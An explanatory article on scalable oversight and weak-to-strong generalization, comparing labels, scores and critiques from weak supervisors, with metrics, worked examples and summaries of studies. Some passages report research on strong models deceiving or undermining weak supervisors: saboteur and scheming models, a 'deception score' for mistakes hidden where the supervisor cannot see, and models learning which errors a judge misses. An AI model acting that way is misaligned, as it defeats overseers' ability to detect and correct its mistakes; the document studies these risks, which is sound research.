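# Labelling, scoring or critiquing: how a weak model can best supervise a stronger one

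## Labels, scores and critiques: what each asks of a weak supervisor

Developers train AI systems on examples of good work, on judgements of the systems' own work, or on both. For today's assistants, people often supply these examples and judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. The method works only while the raters can recognise a good answer, which gets harder as models improve. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), an OpenAI paper, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human could reliably tell whether that code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

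Researchers call the attempt to keep supervision reliable past this point *scalable oversight*. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) lists "labels, reward signals, or critiques" as the forms such supervision can take. A weak supervisor, which may be a person or a small model, can write answers for a stronger model to learn from (labels), rate the stronger model's answers (scores), or say what is wrong with them (critiques). Many researchers expect scoring and critiquing to be easier than labelling, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Experiments are needed to show how far that holds when the answer comes from a much more capable model.

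### One wrong answer, supervised three ways

Suppose we ask a strong model how many whole numbers from 1 to 1000 are divisible by 3 or 5. It counts 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5, adds them, and answers 533. The right answer is 467, because the 66 multiples of 15 are in both groups and the model counted them twice.

A *label* is the supervisor's own answer to the question, produced without seeing the strong model's attempt. The labeller here has to find 467. The strong model then trains on that question and answer, along with many others. A labeller who makes the same double-counting mistake puts 533 into the training data, and training reinforces the error. The labeller also can't use the parts the strong model got right, such as the 333 and the 200.

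A *score* is a verdict on a given answer: right or wrong, a grade, or a preference between two answers. The supervisor, now a *judge*, sees the question and the answer 533 and need only say "wrong". A judge who suspects that fewer than half of all numbers qualify can reject 533 without knowing the exact total. Developers can use scores as rewards in training, or to pick the best of several answers. But "wrong" alone gives the strong model little information, so it has to find a better answer through further attempts. A judge who guesses will also be right some of the time.

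A *critique* is a written statement of what is wrong with an answer or how to revise it. The *critic* sees what the judge sees, and only needs to write that the model counted multiples of 15 twice. It can find this error by trying the method on the numbers 1 to 15. The method adds five multiples of 3 to three multiples of 5 and gets 8, but counting by hand gives 7 (3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15). The critic doesn't have to work out 66 or 467, because the strong model does the subtraction when it uses the critique to revise its answer.

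Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, set these jobs out by their inputs and outputs. With Q for question, A for answer and C for critique:

- labelling: Q → A
- scoring: Q, A → yes or no
- critiquing: Q, A → C
- revising, which falls to the strong model: Q, A, C → a new A

One of their test tasks shows how small a critique can be. A model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629. The critic only has to say that the hundred-thousands digit should be 4.

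Researchers differ on how much a critique must contain. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) require only a general direction that does not mislead, such as that a condition is missing or a boundary case needs checking. The weak critic need not solve the task, find every error or plan the revision. For the counting problem, "check whether the two groups overlap" would qualify. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) require a claim plus a *witness*, meaning evidence that a verifier can check against a small excerpt of the answer. A counterexample, a failing software test and the count from 1 to 15 are all witnesses. A witness that holds up proves the answer wrong, but the answer may still be wrong if no critic produces one. A general direction is easier to write than a witness, but it leaves the strong model to decide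 whether to believe it.

That decision matters because critics also report faults that are not there. Suppose the critic writes that 333 should be 334, which is a *false criticism* because 3 × 334 is 1002. A strong model that accepts it changes its answer from 533 to 534 and keeps its real mistake. When the original answer was right, a false criticism can make it wrong. Saunders and colleagues required their models to critique even perfect answers. To deal with the consequences, they proposed two yes-or-no scores, one for whether the answer has any flaw and one for whether the critique is valid. So even with a critic, somebody still has to judge whether there is anything to criticise.

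It also matters who writes the critique. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, a weak model criticises and a strong model revises. Saunders and colleagues had models write critiques to help human evaluators notice flaws. The human still judges the work, but with more information, and evidence that this helps does not show that a weak critic can improve a strong model.

### How to measure a judge

A judge can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one, and a single percentage can hide one of these mistakes. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures them separately. The researchers know the correct answer to each problem, called the *ground truth*, but don't show it to the judge. The *true positive rate* is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and the *true negative rate* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. *Balanced accuracy* is the average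 of the two rates.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can be higher for a judge that accepts everything than for one that checks. If a strong model gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, a judge that accepts them all is 80% accurate. A judge that checks them, accepting 60 of the right answers and rejecting 15 of the wrong ones, is only 75% accurate.

| Measure | Accepts everything | Checks |
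|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 75% |
| True negative rate | 0% | 75% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 75% |
| Macro-F1 | 44% | 69% |

The judge that never catches an error has the highest accuracy. Accuracy also becomes more misleading as the strong model improves. If 95 of the model's 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is 95% accurate but catches none of the five errors.

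*Macro-F1*, the last row, needs a little more explanation. An F1 score combines two questions about one kind of verdict. For "right", they are how many of the right answers the judge accepted, and how many of the answers it accepted were right. Macro-F1 works this out for "right" and for "wrong" and averages the results. Writing TP for right answers accepted, FN for right answers rejected, TN for wrong answers rejected and FP for wrong answers accepted:

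Macro-F1 = ½ × [2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)]

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses macro-F1 because accuracy would reward judges that default to one verdict. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for accepting and rejecting answers, so a judge that accepts everything gets zero for the second. This was a particular concern because the judges tended to agree with a strong model that argued for its own answer. The paper also points out that, in training, accepting a wrong answer teaches the strong model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

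Macro-F1 also has a weakness, because it changes with the proportion of answers that are wrong. The checking judge in the table scores 69% when a fifth of the answers are wrong, but would score 75% if half were wrong, even if it judged no differently. For this reason, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, prefer the measure in their title. In one of their cases, 8.3% of a model's responses broke a rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable responses, while a second caught 57% and cleared 92%. Accuracy and macro-F1 both ranked the second judge higher, but balanced accuracy ranked the first higher.

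Their argument for balanced accuracy starts from what a judge does to a real difference between two models. If a model's true share of right answers is x, the judge will report

y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x)

where TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. A real improvement therefore shows up multiplied by TPR − FPR. For the checking judge that factor is 0.75 − 0.25, so a ten-point gain looks like five. For the judge that accepts everything the factor is zero: every model gets the same report, and training on its scores would have nothing to work with. Balanced accuracy ranks judges exactly as this factor does.

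These measures apply to scores. For labels, the natural measure is how often the label is correct, and for critiques it is whether the revised answer is better than the original. A judge's balanced accuracy of 75% therefore can't be compared directly with a labeller's accuracy of 60%. To compare the three forms of supervision, an experimenter has to measure the strong model's final performance under each.

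### Standing in for the human supervisor

Experimenters need to know the right answers to grade a weak supervisor, but the case that matters is the one where nobody knows them. They usually get around this by choosing tasks with known answers, hiding those answers from the supervisor, and making sure that the supervisor is weak.

Bowman and colleagues study weak supervision with people, in a design called *sandwiching*. They choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts take part only at the end, to grade the outcome. In their trial run, the researchers used answer keys instead of experts. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering either specialised exam questions or questions about a story of some 5,000 words, for which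 they had five minutes. They beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. To keep the supervisors weak, the researchers left out one of the five participants on each task, who did too well without help (84% on the exam questions, against 57% for the others). *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to non-experts who direct a model's software work, with the aim of closing the gap between non-expert and expert supervision.

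Burns and colleagues replace the person with a small model. They fine-tune it (train it further) on ground truth for a task, which makes it a competent but limited supervisor, and have it label questions it has not seen. They then train a strong model on those labels, and a second copy of the strong model on ground truth to show how well it could have done with perfect supervision. Ground truth is otherwise used only to grade the results. The arrangement is cheap and quick, and it works with any pair of models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the weak model stands in for humans, and the strong one for the much-smarter-than-human models that people might one day have to oversee.

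A weak model supervising a stronger one is an imperfect analogy for people supervising future models. Burns and colleagues warn that small models may not make the mistakes that people would make. Future models will probably also represent human behaviour very well, which could make it easier for them to learn a human supervisor's errors as well as the intended task. Today's strong models have already been trained on a great deal of human-level work, so their abilities may be artificially easy to draw out. Even between today's models, results do not always carry over. Anthropic's AI agents searched for better ways to train on weak supervision and found several that worked on two small open models. When researchers tried one on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement.

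### A stronger signal, or better learning from a weak one

Research on the problem has split into two camps, which Ansh Radhakrishnan and co-authors describe in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. One camp tries to strengthen the supervisor's signal, for instance by letting a judge hear two copies of the strong model argue against each other. The other accepts a weak signal and tries to get the strong model to learn the right thing from it anyway. Many writers keep the name "scalable oversight" for the first camp and call the second "weak-to-strong generalization". *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) distinguishes them by what the weak party supplies, which in scalable oversight is rewards rather than, say, data for fine-tuning. That is close to the difference between scores and labels. Weak critiques fit neither camp neatly, since the signal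 stays weak and the strong model has to work out how to use it.

Jan Leike (2023), a co-author of the OpenAI paper, argued in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that either approach could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly, but he expected to need both. He was wary of relying on generalization by itself because it requires a "leap of faith" on tasks that nobody can evaluate, and a superhuman model would probably notice when its developers were taking one.

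Radhakrishnan and co-authors propose treating the two as a single line of research with a shared test, which withholds the ground truth for some domain, allows any method, and compares how well the resulting strong models perform. If a weak model plays the human, it may train on some ground-truth labels, but no other model may. Because any method is allowed, hybrids can compete too. In one of their examples, a human rater asks the model to criticise two candidate answers, picks the better one and says how sure the choice is. A second model then learns to predict the rater's preferences from the confident choices only. This method uses critiques to help the rater score answers, and it treats those scores as unreliable.

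They want a separate, harsher test for models that might deliberately undermine their supervision, with one team building saboteur models and the other having to show that its method still performs. They doubt that this would be a fair test of every weak-to-strong method, and they don't yet see a clear way to gain confidence that such methods would work on a scheming model.

The two camps had rarely used the same experimental setup because a judge has to be able to follow instructions and weigh an argument, and the weakest supervisors in the OpenAI experiments, at about the level of GPT-2, were far below that. Newer small models have made shared setups easier. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of Anthropic's project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tuned four earlier methods by hand, including training on weak labels and critic training, with the same weak teacher, strong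 model and final measure. On a test of which chat reply people prefer, the best of the four closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on ground truth. The critic, though, was the strong model, which learned to write critiques that would help the weak teacher judge, and none of the four methods had the weak model write the critiques.

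## Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Labelling is the simplest way to supervise a strong model, so critiquing is only worth the extra effort if it works better. Labelling is harder to beat than it sounds, because a strong model trained on a weak model's labels usually becomes more accurate than the weak model, even though some of the labels are wrong.

Burns and colleagues named this effect *weak-to-strong generalization* and designed the experiment that most later work copies. It compares three accuracies: the small model's own (the *weak performance*), the large model's after training on the small model's labels (the *weak-to-strong performance*), and the large model's after training on ground truth (the *strong ceiling*). The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is the share of the distance from weak performance to ceiling that the large model covers with weak labels alone:

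PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

In one trial, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. A stronger vision model reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on the true labels. Its performance gap recovered (PGR) was therefore (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or about 42%. A PGR of 0% means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% means it did as well as it would have with the true labels.

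A higher PGR doesn't always mean a better model. Another vision model reached only 60.7% accuracy when trained on AlexNet's labels, but its PGR was 58% because it reached just 63.7% when trained on correct labels.

### Language, chess and reward modelling

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. They covered three kinds of task: answering yes-or-no questions converted from 22 language datasets, finding the best move in chess puzzles, and predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred, which is called reward modelling.

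| Task | PGR from weak labels alone | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest strong models | Confidence loss: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and the largest strong model |
| Chess | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before |
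| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training on the text of the replies, without the preferences: 10 to 20 points more |

The *confidence loss* lets the strong model disagree with its labels. Ordinary training pulls the model's prediction towards the weak label. The added term also pulls it towards the model's own current guess, rounded to a firm yes or no:

training target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × strong model's own verdict

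Suppose the weak supervisor gives "yes" a 30% chance and the strong model leans towards "yes", which counts as 1. For the largest models, the weight on the strong model's own answer, α, is 0.75. The target is therefore 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the strong model trains towards "yes" even though the weak label favours "no". α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels dominate at the start.

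The method did slightly worse than plain training when the strong model was small. It also relies on knowing roughly what share of the answers should be "yes", which is practical only when there are few possible answers. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the language experiments with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a strong model of 8 billion. The strong model beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to close. The confidence loss helped on 16 of them, which is only weak evidence of a real effect. Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit with models in this size range.

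Training on weak labels can also make a strong model worse. The GPT-4 models had seen chess games in pretraining, and some of them solved fewer puzzles after training on a much weaker model's labels than they had without that training. PGR doesn't show this, because it measures improvement over the supervisor rather than over what the strong model could already do.

### Why some errors carry over and others don't

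Burns and colleagues base their explanation on what the strong model can already do. A model that can write complicated code should also have some ability to tell whether code follows instructions. The labels then only have to indicate which of the strong model's abilities the task requires, and they can do that even if some are wrong.

Whether the strong model learns the weak model's mistakes depends largely on what kind they are. Suppose the task is to count the numbers divisible by 3 or 5, and one labeller makes random slips in arithmetic. No rule predicts the slips, so the correct method still fits a large set of these labels best. A second labeller always counts the numbers divisible by both 3 and 5 twice. That mistake follows a simple rule, so the strong model can learn it as readily as the correct method.

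Burns and colleagues tested this with artificial labels. They took the true answers to a set of science questions and flipped some at random, so that the labels were no more accurate than a weak model's. A strong model trained on these labels was much more accurate than the labels were. They also built weak supervisors from a subset of the strong model's internal features. The strong model could reproduce every prediction these supervisors made, and it barely improved on them. In the most extreme test, they added the supervisor's verdict to the question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 20% to almost zero, or from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss.

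In the ordinary experiments, larger models copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, though that may not hold when people supervise future models. The strong model could also overfit to the weak labels. When the gap in size was large, its accuracy on reward modelling often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have added about 5 points of PGR on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that point requires ground-truth labels.

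### What theory predicts

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the gain to how far the strong model still disagrees with its labels after training. They call this disagreement the *misfit* and prove that

error of strong model ≤ error of weak supervisor − misfit

The gain is therefore at least as large as the misfit. Suppose the right answer to each of two questions is 10, and the strong model can only give the same number to both. If the supervisor's labels are 8 and 14, the best fit is their average, 11. In squared differences, the supervisor's error is (4 + 16) / 2 = 10, the misfit is (9 + 9) / 2 = 9, and the strong model's error is 1. If the labels are instead 12 and 12, the supervisor is more accurate, with an error of 4, but the strong model copies it exactly, so the misfit is zero and the error stays at 4.

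The proof is geometric. Of all the functions the strong model can learn, training picks the one closest to the weak labels. The true function is also among those it can learn. The line from the weak labels to the trained model therefore meets the line from the trained model to the true function at an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows much as in Pythagoras' theorem.

The result assumes that error means squared difference, that the strong model can represent the truth, and that training finds the best possible fit to unlimited labels. It also assumes that the functions the model can learn form a *convex* set, meaning that the model can also learn any blend of two of those functions. That holds when developers train only the last layer of a network, but generally not when they train the whole network. Charikar and colleagues allow for limited data and an imperfect strong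 model by adding error terms. Their theorem doesn't cover classification, such as yes-or-no questions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to the standard training loss for classification. The paper also removes the convexity assumption by blending several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

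Anyone can measure misfit without ground truth, but it indicates a gain only if the model that disagrees with the labels is the one that can represent the task. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the better one supplied the labels, the misfit matched how much performance the other model lost.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a condition called *expansion* under which a strong classifier can avoid copying its weak teacher's errors. Wrongly labelled examples must have many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases. If the strong model usually gives neighbours the same label, copying a wrong label would also make it mislabel many of those neighbours, which would raise its training loss.

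A weak labeller might be a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". This rule mislabels "it was incredible how bored I was" as positive. A strong model that represents meaning will place that sentence close to other complaints, most of them labelled correctly, and so can classify it as negative despite its label. A model that only counts words can fit every label by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", in which case it learns nothing beyond the rule. Whether training on the weak labels works therefore depends on the strong model as well as the labels.

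This makes the supervisor's accuracy a poor guide to how useful its labels are, as the two supervisors in the tiny example showed. Li and Cai (2026) work this out in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for squared error and models that learn linearly from their labels. In this setting, the labels' usefulness depends on the part of the supervisor's error that remains after the strong model's training. They construct two cases with the same questions, weak labels and trained models, which differ only in the hidden true answers. Training on one supervisor's labels helps in one case and hurts in the other, so a developer can't tell which case they are in from any amount of unlabelled data, but can from a limited number of correct labels. EleutherAI similarly concluded that even if a model happens to generalize well, confirming it takes a check more reliable than the weak supervisor.

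### When a label is really a score

In the reward-modelling task, the weak supervisor reads two replies and estimates which one people would prefer. This preference is a score, so the founding paper on weak labels also includes a test of scoring by a weak model. Some of the paper's poorest results came from that test.

In many of the language tasks, labelling is also close to scoring. To turn multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no questions, Burns and colleagues showed the supervisor a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was correct. Other datasets, such as those on sentiment, ask for an ordinary label. Of the three settings, only chess always requires the supervisor to find its own answer, and the weakest supervisors were almost no use there. The settings differ in too many other ways to show whether labelling or scoring works better.

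The preferences and verdicts in these experiments resembled labels in that the strong model had not written the answers to win the supervisor's approval. Burns and colleagues left out the later step of training a model on scores of its own answers, which introduces other problems.

Labelling without seeing the strong model's answers gives two protections that scoring and critiquing lack. A fluent but wrong answer can't persuade the supervisor, as it might persuade a judge. And because the supervisor can finish all the labels before training starts, the strong model can't learn during training which mistakes the supervisor lets through.

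### Choosing and improving the labels

Burns and colleagues tried to filter out wrong labels by keeping only those the weak supervisor was most confident about. They found that this helped only when the labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, get more out of the idea by looking inside the supervisor. They train a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activity as it finishes an answer, whether the answer is right. They then train the strong model only on the labels that this network trusts most. These are the test accuracies for one pair from the Qwen3 family of open models, with a supervisor of 0.6 billion parameters and a strong model of 14 billion:

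| | Multiple-choice questions | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 52.6% | 6.9% |
| Strong model before training | 79.4% | 0.0% |
| Trained on unfiltered weak labels | 86.0% | 38.1% |
| Trained on trusted weak labels | 87.1% | 44.1% |
| Trained on ground truth | 87.0% | 39.9% |

On the multiple-choice questions, the strong model was far ahead of its supervisor before training began. PGR measures progress from the supervisor's score. By that measure, the untrained model had already recovered 78% of the gap, and training on unfiltered labels raised this to 97%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure from the untrained model's score instead, which gives 87% for unfiltered labels. Their measure is stricter here, and its percentages can't be compared with PGR.

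On chess, the strong model did better when trained on the trusted labels than on ground truth for the same number of randomly chosen puzzles. The filter tended to pick easier puzzles. When the researchers kept the chosen puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, the strong model scored 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. Difficulty explains only part of that advantage, because a random set of the same difficulty didn't help the 14-billion-parameter model.

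The gains also depend on the models. With a 1-billion-parameter supervisor and a 13-billion-parameter strong model from another family, OLMo2, trusted labels brought chess accuracy to 41.5%, compared with 54.5% for ground-truth labels. The filter also needs correct labels to learn from. These can come from a different dataset with the same format, but the filter did worse when the format changed. This is a problem if nobody has correct answers anywhere in the supervisor's field.

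Better training methods can also recover more of the performance gap from weak labels. On preferences between chat replies, human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap. Anthropic's AI agents reached 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. According to The Decoder, the agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that shared a forum and had access to an evaluation server. Calculating PGR requires ground truth, so a search guided by it uses feedback that a real weak supervisor would lack. When Anthropic tried one method in production, the gains did not carry over.

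Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use the strong model to improve the labels before it trains on them. Two copies of the strong model, which has 14 billion parameters, argue for and against a proposed answer over three turns. The weak model, which has 7 billion parameters, is trained on ground-truth labels to judge whether the answer is correct after reading the transcript. For each new question, four weak models trained this way read different debates, and the average of their verdicts becomes the label for training the strong model.

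| Dataset | Weak supervisor | Plain weak labels (PGR) | Labels after debate (PGR) | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 90.0% | 91.5% (44%) | 92.6% (76%) | 93.4% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.0% | 88.0% (51%) | 88.7% (69%) | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA (reading) | 87.5% | 88.2% (30%) | 88.8% (57%) | 89.8% |
| AnthropicHH (chat preferences) | 48.8% | 49.5% (35%) | 50.2% (70%) | 50.8% |

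Debate came out ahead on all four datasets, but the gap between the weak model and the strong model's ceiling is only two to four points, so a gain of 1.1 points in accuracy on SciQ adds 32 points of PGR. On AnthropicHH, even the ceiling is close to chance, so the PGR of 70% means very little. Most of the benefit depended on combining several debates. When the labels came from a single weak model that had read one debate, the strong model scored 91.7% on SciQ, hardly better than with plain labels.

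With debate, the labels are also no longer independent of the strong model, because the weak model reads the strong model's arguments before labelling. A persuasive argument for the wrong side could mislead it, which the opposing debater is meant to prevent. When a single copy of the strong model argued for a randomly chosen side with no opponent, the results were about the same as with plain labels.

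### Failures the supervisor can't see

A strong model's average accuracy can improve while its remaining mistakes concentrate where the weak supervisor is least able to notice them. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, tested for this by giving the strong model two conflicting goals. A weak model supplied the labels for harmlessness by choosing between pairs of replies. In one version of the experiment, training also rewarded the strong model for some of its harmful choices. In a more realistic version, the strong model also trained on examples of helpfulness.

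The researchers then found the cases that the strong model got right when trained on harmlessness alone but wrong once they added the second goal. Their *deception score* is the share of these new mistakes that fall where the strong model knows the right answer and the weak one doesn't. A model counts as knowing an answer if a version of it trained on ground truth gives that answer at least 75% confidence. A supervisor who checked the strong model only on cases the weak model knows would miss every mistake included in the score. In the first set of experiments, the scores were around 20% or higher and rose as the gap between the two models widened. Some passed 50% when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2 model.

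Part of the rise in the deception score is expected, because a more capable strong model knows more things that its supervisor doesn't. Yang and colleagues checked this for one supervisor and found that the score grew faster than this gap in knowledge. They conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive. However, the score measures only where mistakes fall, so it can't show intent. Where the weak model is unsure, its label is close to 50%, which does little to constrain the strong model when another goal conflicts with it. The pattern persisted when the strong model saw only which reply the supervisor preferred, without any probabilities, but even those labels would give poor protection where the supervisor lacks knowledge, because they are more often wrong there.

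Training only on the weak model's correct and confident labels did not solve the problem. This filtering removes bad labels, but it leaves the strong model with no guidance on the cases the weak model can't handle. The deception scores fell, though not to zero, when a model of intermediate size learned from the weak model and then labelled data for the strong one. Yang and colleagues suggest that the intermediate model could handle some of the cases that the weak model couldn't.

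## Why checking an answer may be easier than finding one

A supervisor who can't answer a question may still be able to check someone else's answer. If so, scores and critiques could guide a strong model on some of the questions where weak labels fail. Leike makes this case in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). His examples range from logic puzzles to smartphones, which buyers can compare without being able to build them. He hoped that AI systems would eventually do most AI safety research and that people could concentrate on evaluating it.

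### Puzzles, memory and criticism

The most precise version of the argument comes from the theory of computation. In a puzzle called 3-SAT, the solver has to set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied. Each condition names three variables, as in "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". With 30 variables there are more than a billion possible settings, and the solver may have to search many of them. Checking a proposed setting takes one pass through the conditions.

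Computer scientists use *P* for the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly and *NP* for the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Every problem in P is also in NP, but most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P. Solutions to those problems would be quick to check but slow to find.

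Saunders and colleagues apply this scheme to supervision by treating a human as a computer that can only do quick calculations, and a model as one with no such limit. A human who writes labels can only teach the model to solve problems in P, because the human has to solve them first. A human who scores answers can teach it to solve problems in NP. Critiques extend this to problems that ask for an answer with no valid objection. But here the unlimited model finds the objections, and the human only has to recognise a valid one. The analogy therefore supports using a strong critic to help a weak judge, but offers little evidence about weak critics.

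Checking an answer takes less work than finding one because it avoids a search. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone who can check answers can also produce them, by proposing candidates and testing each one. A weak supervisor with a reliable check and unlimited time could therefore write correct labels. The more candidates it would have to try, the more effort it saves by scoring answers instead. For a story or a business plan, the check is only a rough judgement of quality, so a candidate that passes is more likely to be good but isn't guaranteed to be.

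Checking may be easier for facts too, but for a different reason. People who can't recall a name can often pick it from a list. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, argue that language models should show a similar difference. "Is Paris the capital of France?" leaves a model with two possible replies, while "What is the capital of France?" requires it to produce the right words from its whole vocabulary. They distinguish this factual gap and the computational gap in puzzles from an aesthetic gap, in which people can recognise great prose without being able to write it or explain what makes it great.

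A critic sometimes needs to check or understand less than a judge does. To accept a proposed solution to a 3-SAT problem, a judge must check every condition, while a critic only has to find one that fails. Similarly, someone reading a long program can report a bug in one function without understanding the rest, solving the programming task or deciding whether the program is good overall. Another person can then confirm the bug, which Saunders and colleagues say is easier than finding it. The critic's task is even easier if it only has to suggest something to recheck, as Jin and colleagues allow.

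Saunders and colleagues expected critiques to be harder than scores, because people often notice that something is wrong before they can say what. Most people can tell a cat from a dog in a photograph, but few could explain why a particular cat is not a dog. Criticising may not always be easier than doing, either. Criticising a poor plot is easier than writing a good story, but someone who knows how to smile for a photograph may be unable to say why another person's smile looks false. The difficulty of critiquing therefore depends on whether the critic has to identify the fault or can just point tentatively to a possible problem.

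### Yes-or-no questions

When a question has only two possible answers, checking an answer is no easier than finding one, because there is nothing to search for. If a strong model says that 91 is prime, a judge who marks this as wrong is saying that 91 is not prime. A labeller would have to say the same thing, so the judge needs the same knowledge as the labeller.

The strong model's reasoning can make its answer to a yes-or-no question easier to check. Suppose the model says that 91 is prime because 2, 3, 5 and 7 do not divide it. A supervisor who wouldn't have known which numbers to try can now test these four and find that 7 × 13 = 91. An experiment with yes-or-no questions can therefore test whether checking is easier only if it shows the judge some reasoning as well as the answer. If the judge sees only the answer, any difference between labels and scores must come from something else,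 such as a tendency to agree with whatever the judge is shown.

### Scoring by comparison

For questions with more than two possible answers, a supervisor who can label can always score. The supervisor works out an answer, accepts the strong model's answer if it matches, and rejects it otherwise. This method takes no skill at checking, so it is a useful baseline for judges meant to have that skill.

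Suppose a weak model answers 40% of questions correctly and a strong one 70%, and that whether one is right has no bearing on whether the other is. When the strong model is wrong, the weak model happens to give the same wrong answer 10% of the time. For 100 questions, comparison gives these verdicts:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model right | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| Strong model wrong | 3 | 27 | 30 |
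| Total | 31 | 69 | 100 |

The verdict is correct 55 times (28 + 27), so comparison is less accurate than accepting everything, which would be correct 70 times. Yet 28 of the 31 accepted answers are right, or 90%. Those 31 answers might be very useful as training examples, since the weak model's own labels would be right only 40% of the time. The verdicts would be less useful as rewards, because the strong model would not be rewarded for 42 of its 70 right answers.

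The true negative rate is 90% and the balanced accuracy is 65%, but the true positive rate is only 40%, which is the weak model's own accuracy. A judge that compares each answer with its own can't recognise a right answer unless it could have produced that answer itself, so it doesn't help on the questions that the weak model can't label correctly.

The assumption of independence is also unrealistic, because both models tend to fail on hard questions. Suppose that half of 200 questions are easy and half are hard, with the same overall accuracies as before:

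| | 100 easy questions | 100 hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model's accuracy | 70% | 10% |
| Strong model's accuracy | 90% | 50% |
| Right answers accepted | 63 | 5 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 1 | 5 |

With comparison, half of the accepted answers to hard questions are wrong, which is no better than the strong model does without supervision. Overall, 92% of accepted answers are right, slightly more than before, but nearly all accepted answers are to easy questions.

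Models also share wrong answers more often than the example assumes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong option. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they chose randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

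These rates can replace the one in the first example, where the weak model is wrong 60% of the time. If the two models give the same answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the weak model repeats 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the strong model's errors. The original figure of 10% corresponds to an agreement rate of about 17%.

| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Wrong answers accepted, out of 30 | Share of accepted answers that are right |
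|---|---|---|
| 17% (original example) | 3 | 90% |
| 42% (HuggingFace) | 8 | 79% |
| 60% (Helm) | 11 | 72% |
| 87% (Colombian law) | 16 | 64% |

Accepting every answer would give 70%. Comparison hardly improves on that at the Helm rate and does worse at the Colombian rate. The agreement rates come from ordinary pairs or groups of models rather than from weak supervisors and strong models, so the table only shows how sensitive comparison is to shared errors. Comparison should work best on open questions, where wrong answers can differ in many ways, and worst where models are especially likely to choose the same wrong option.

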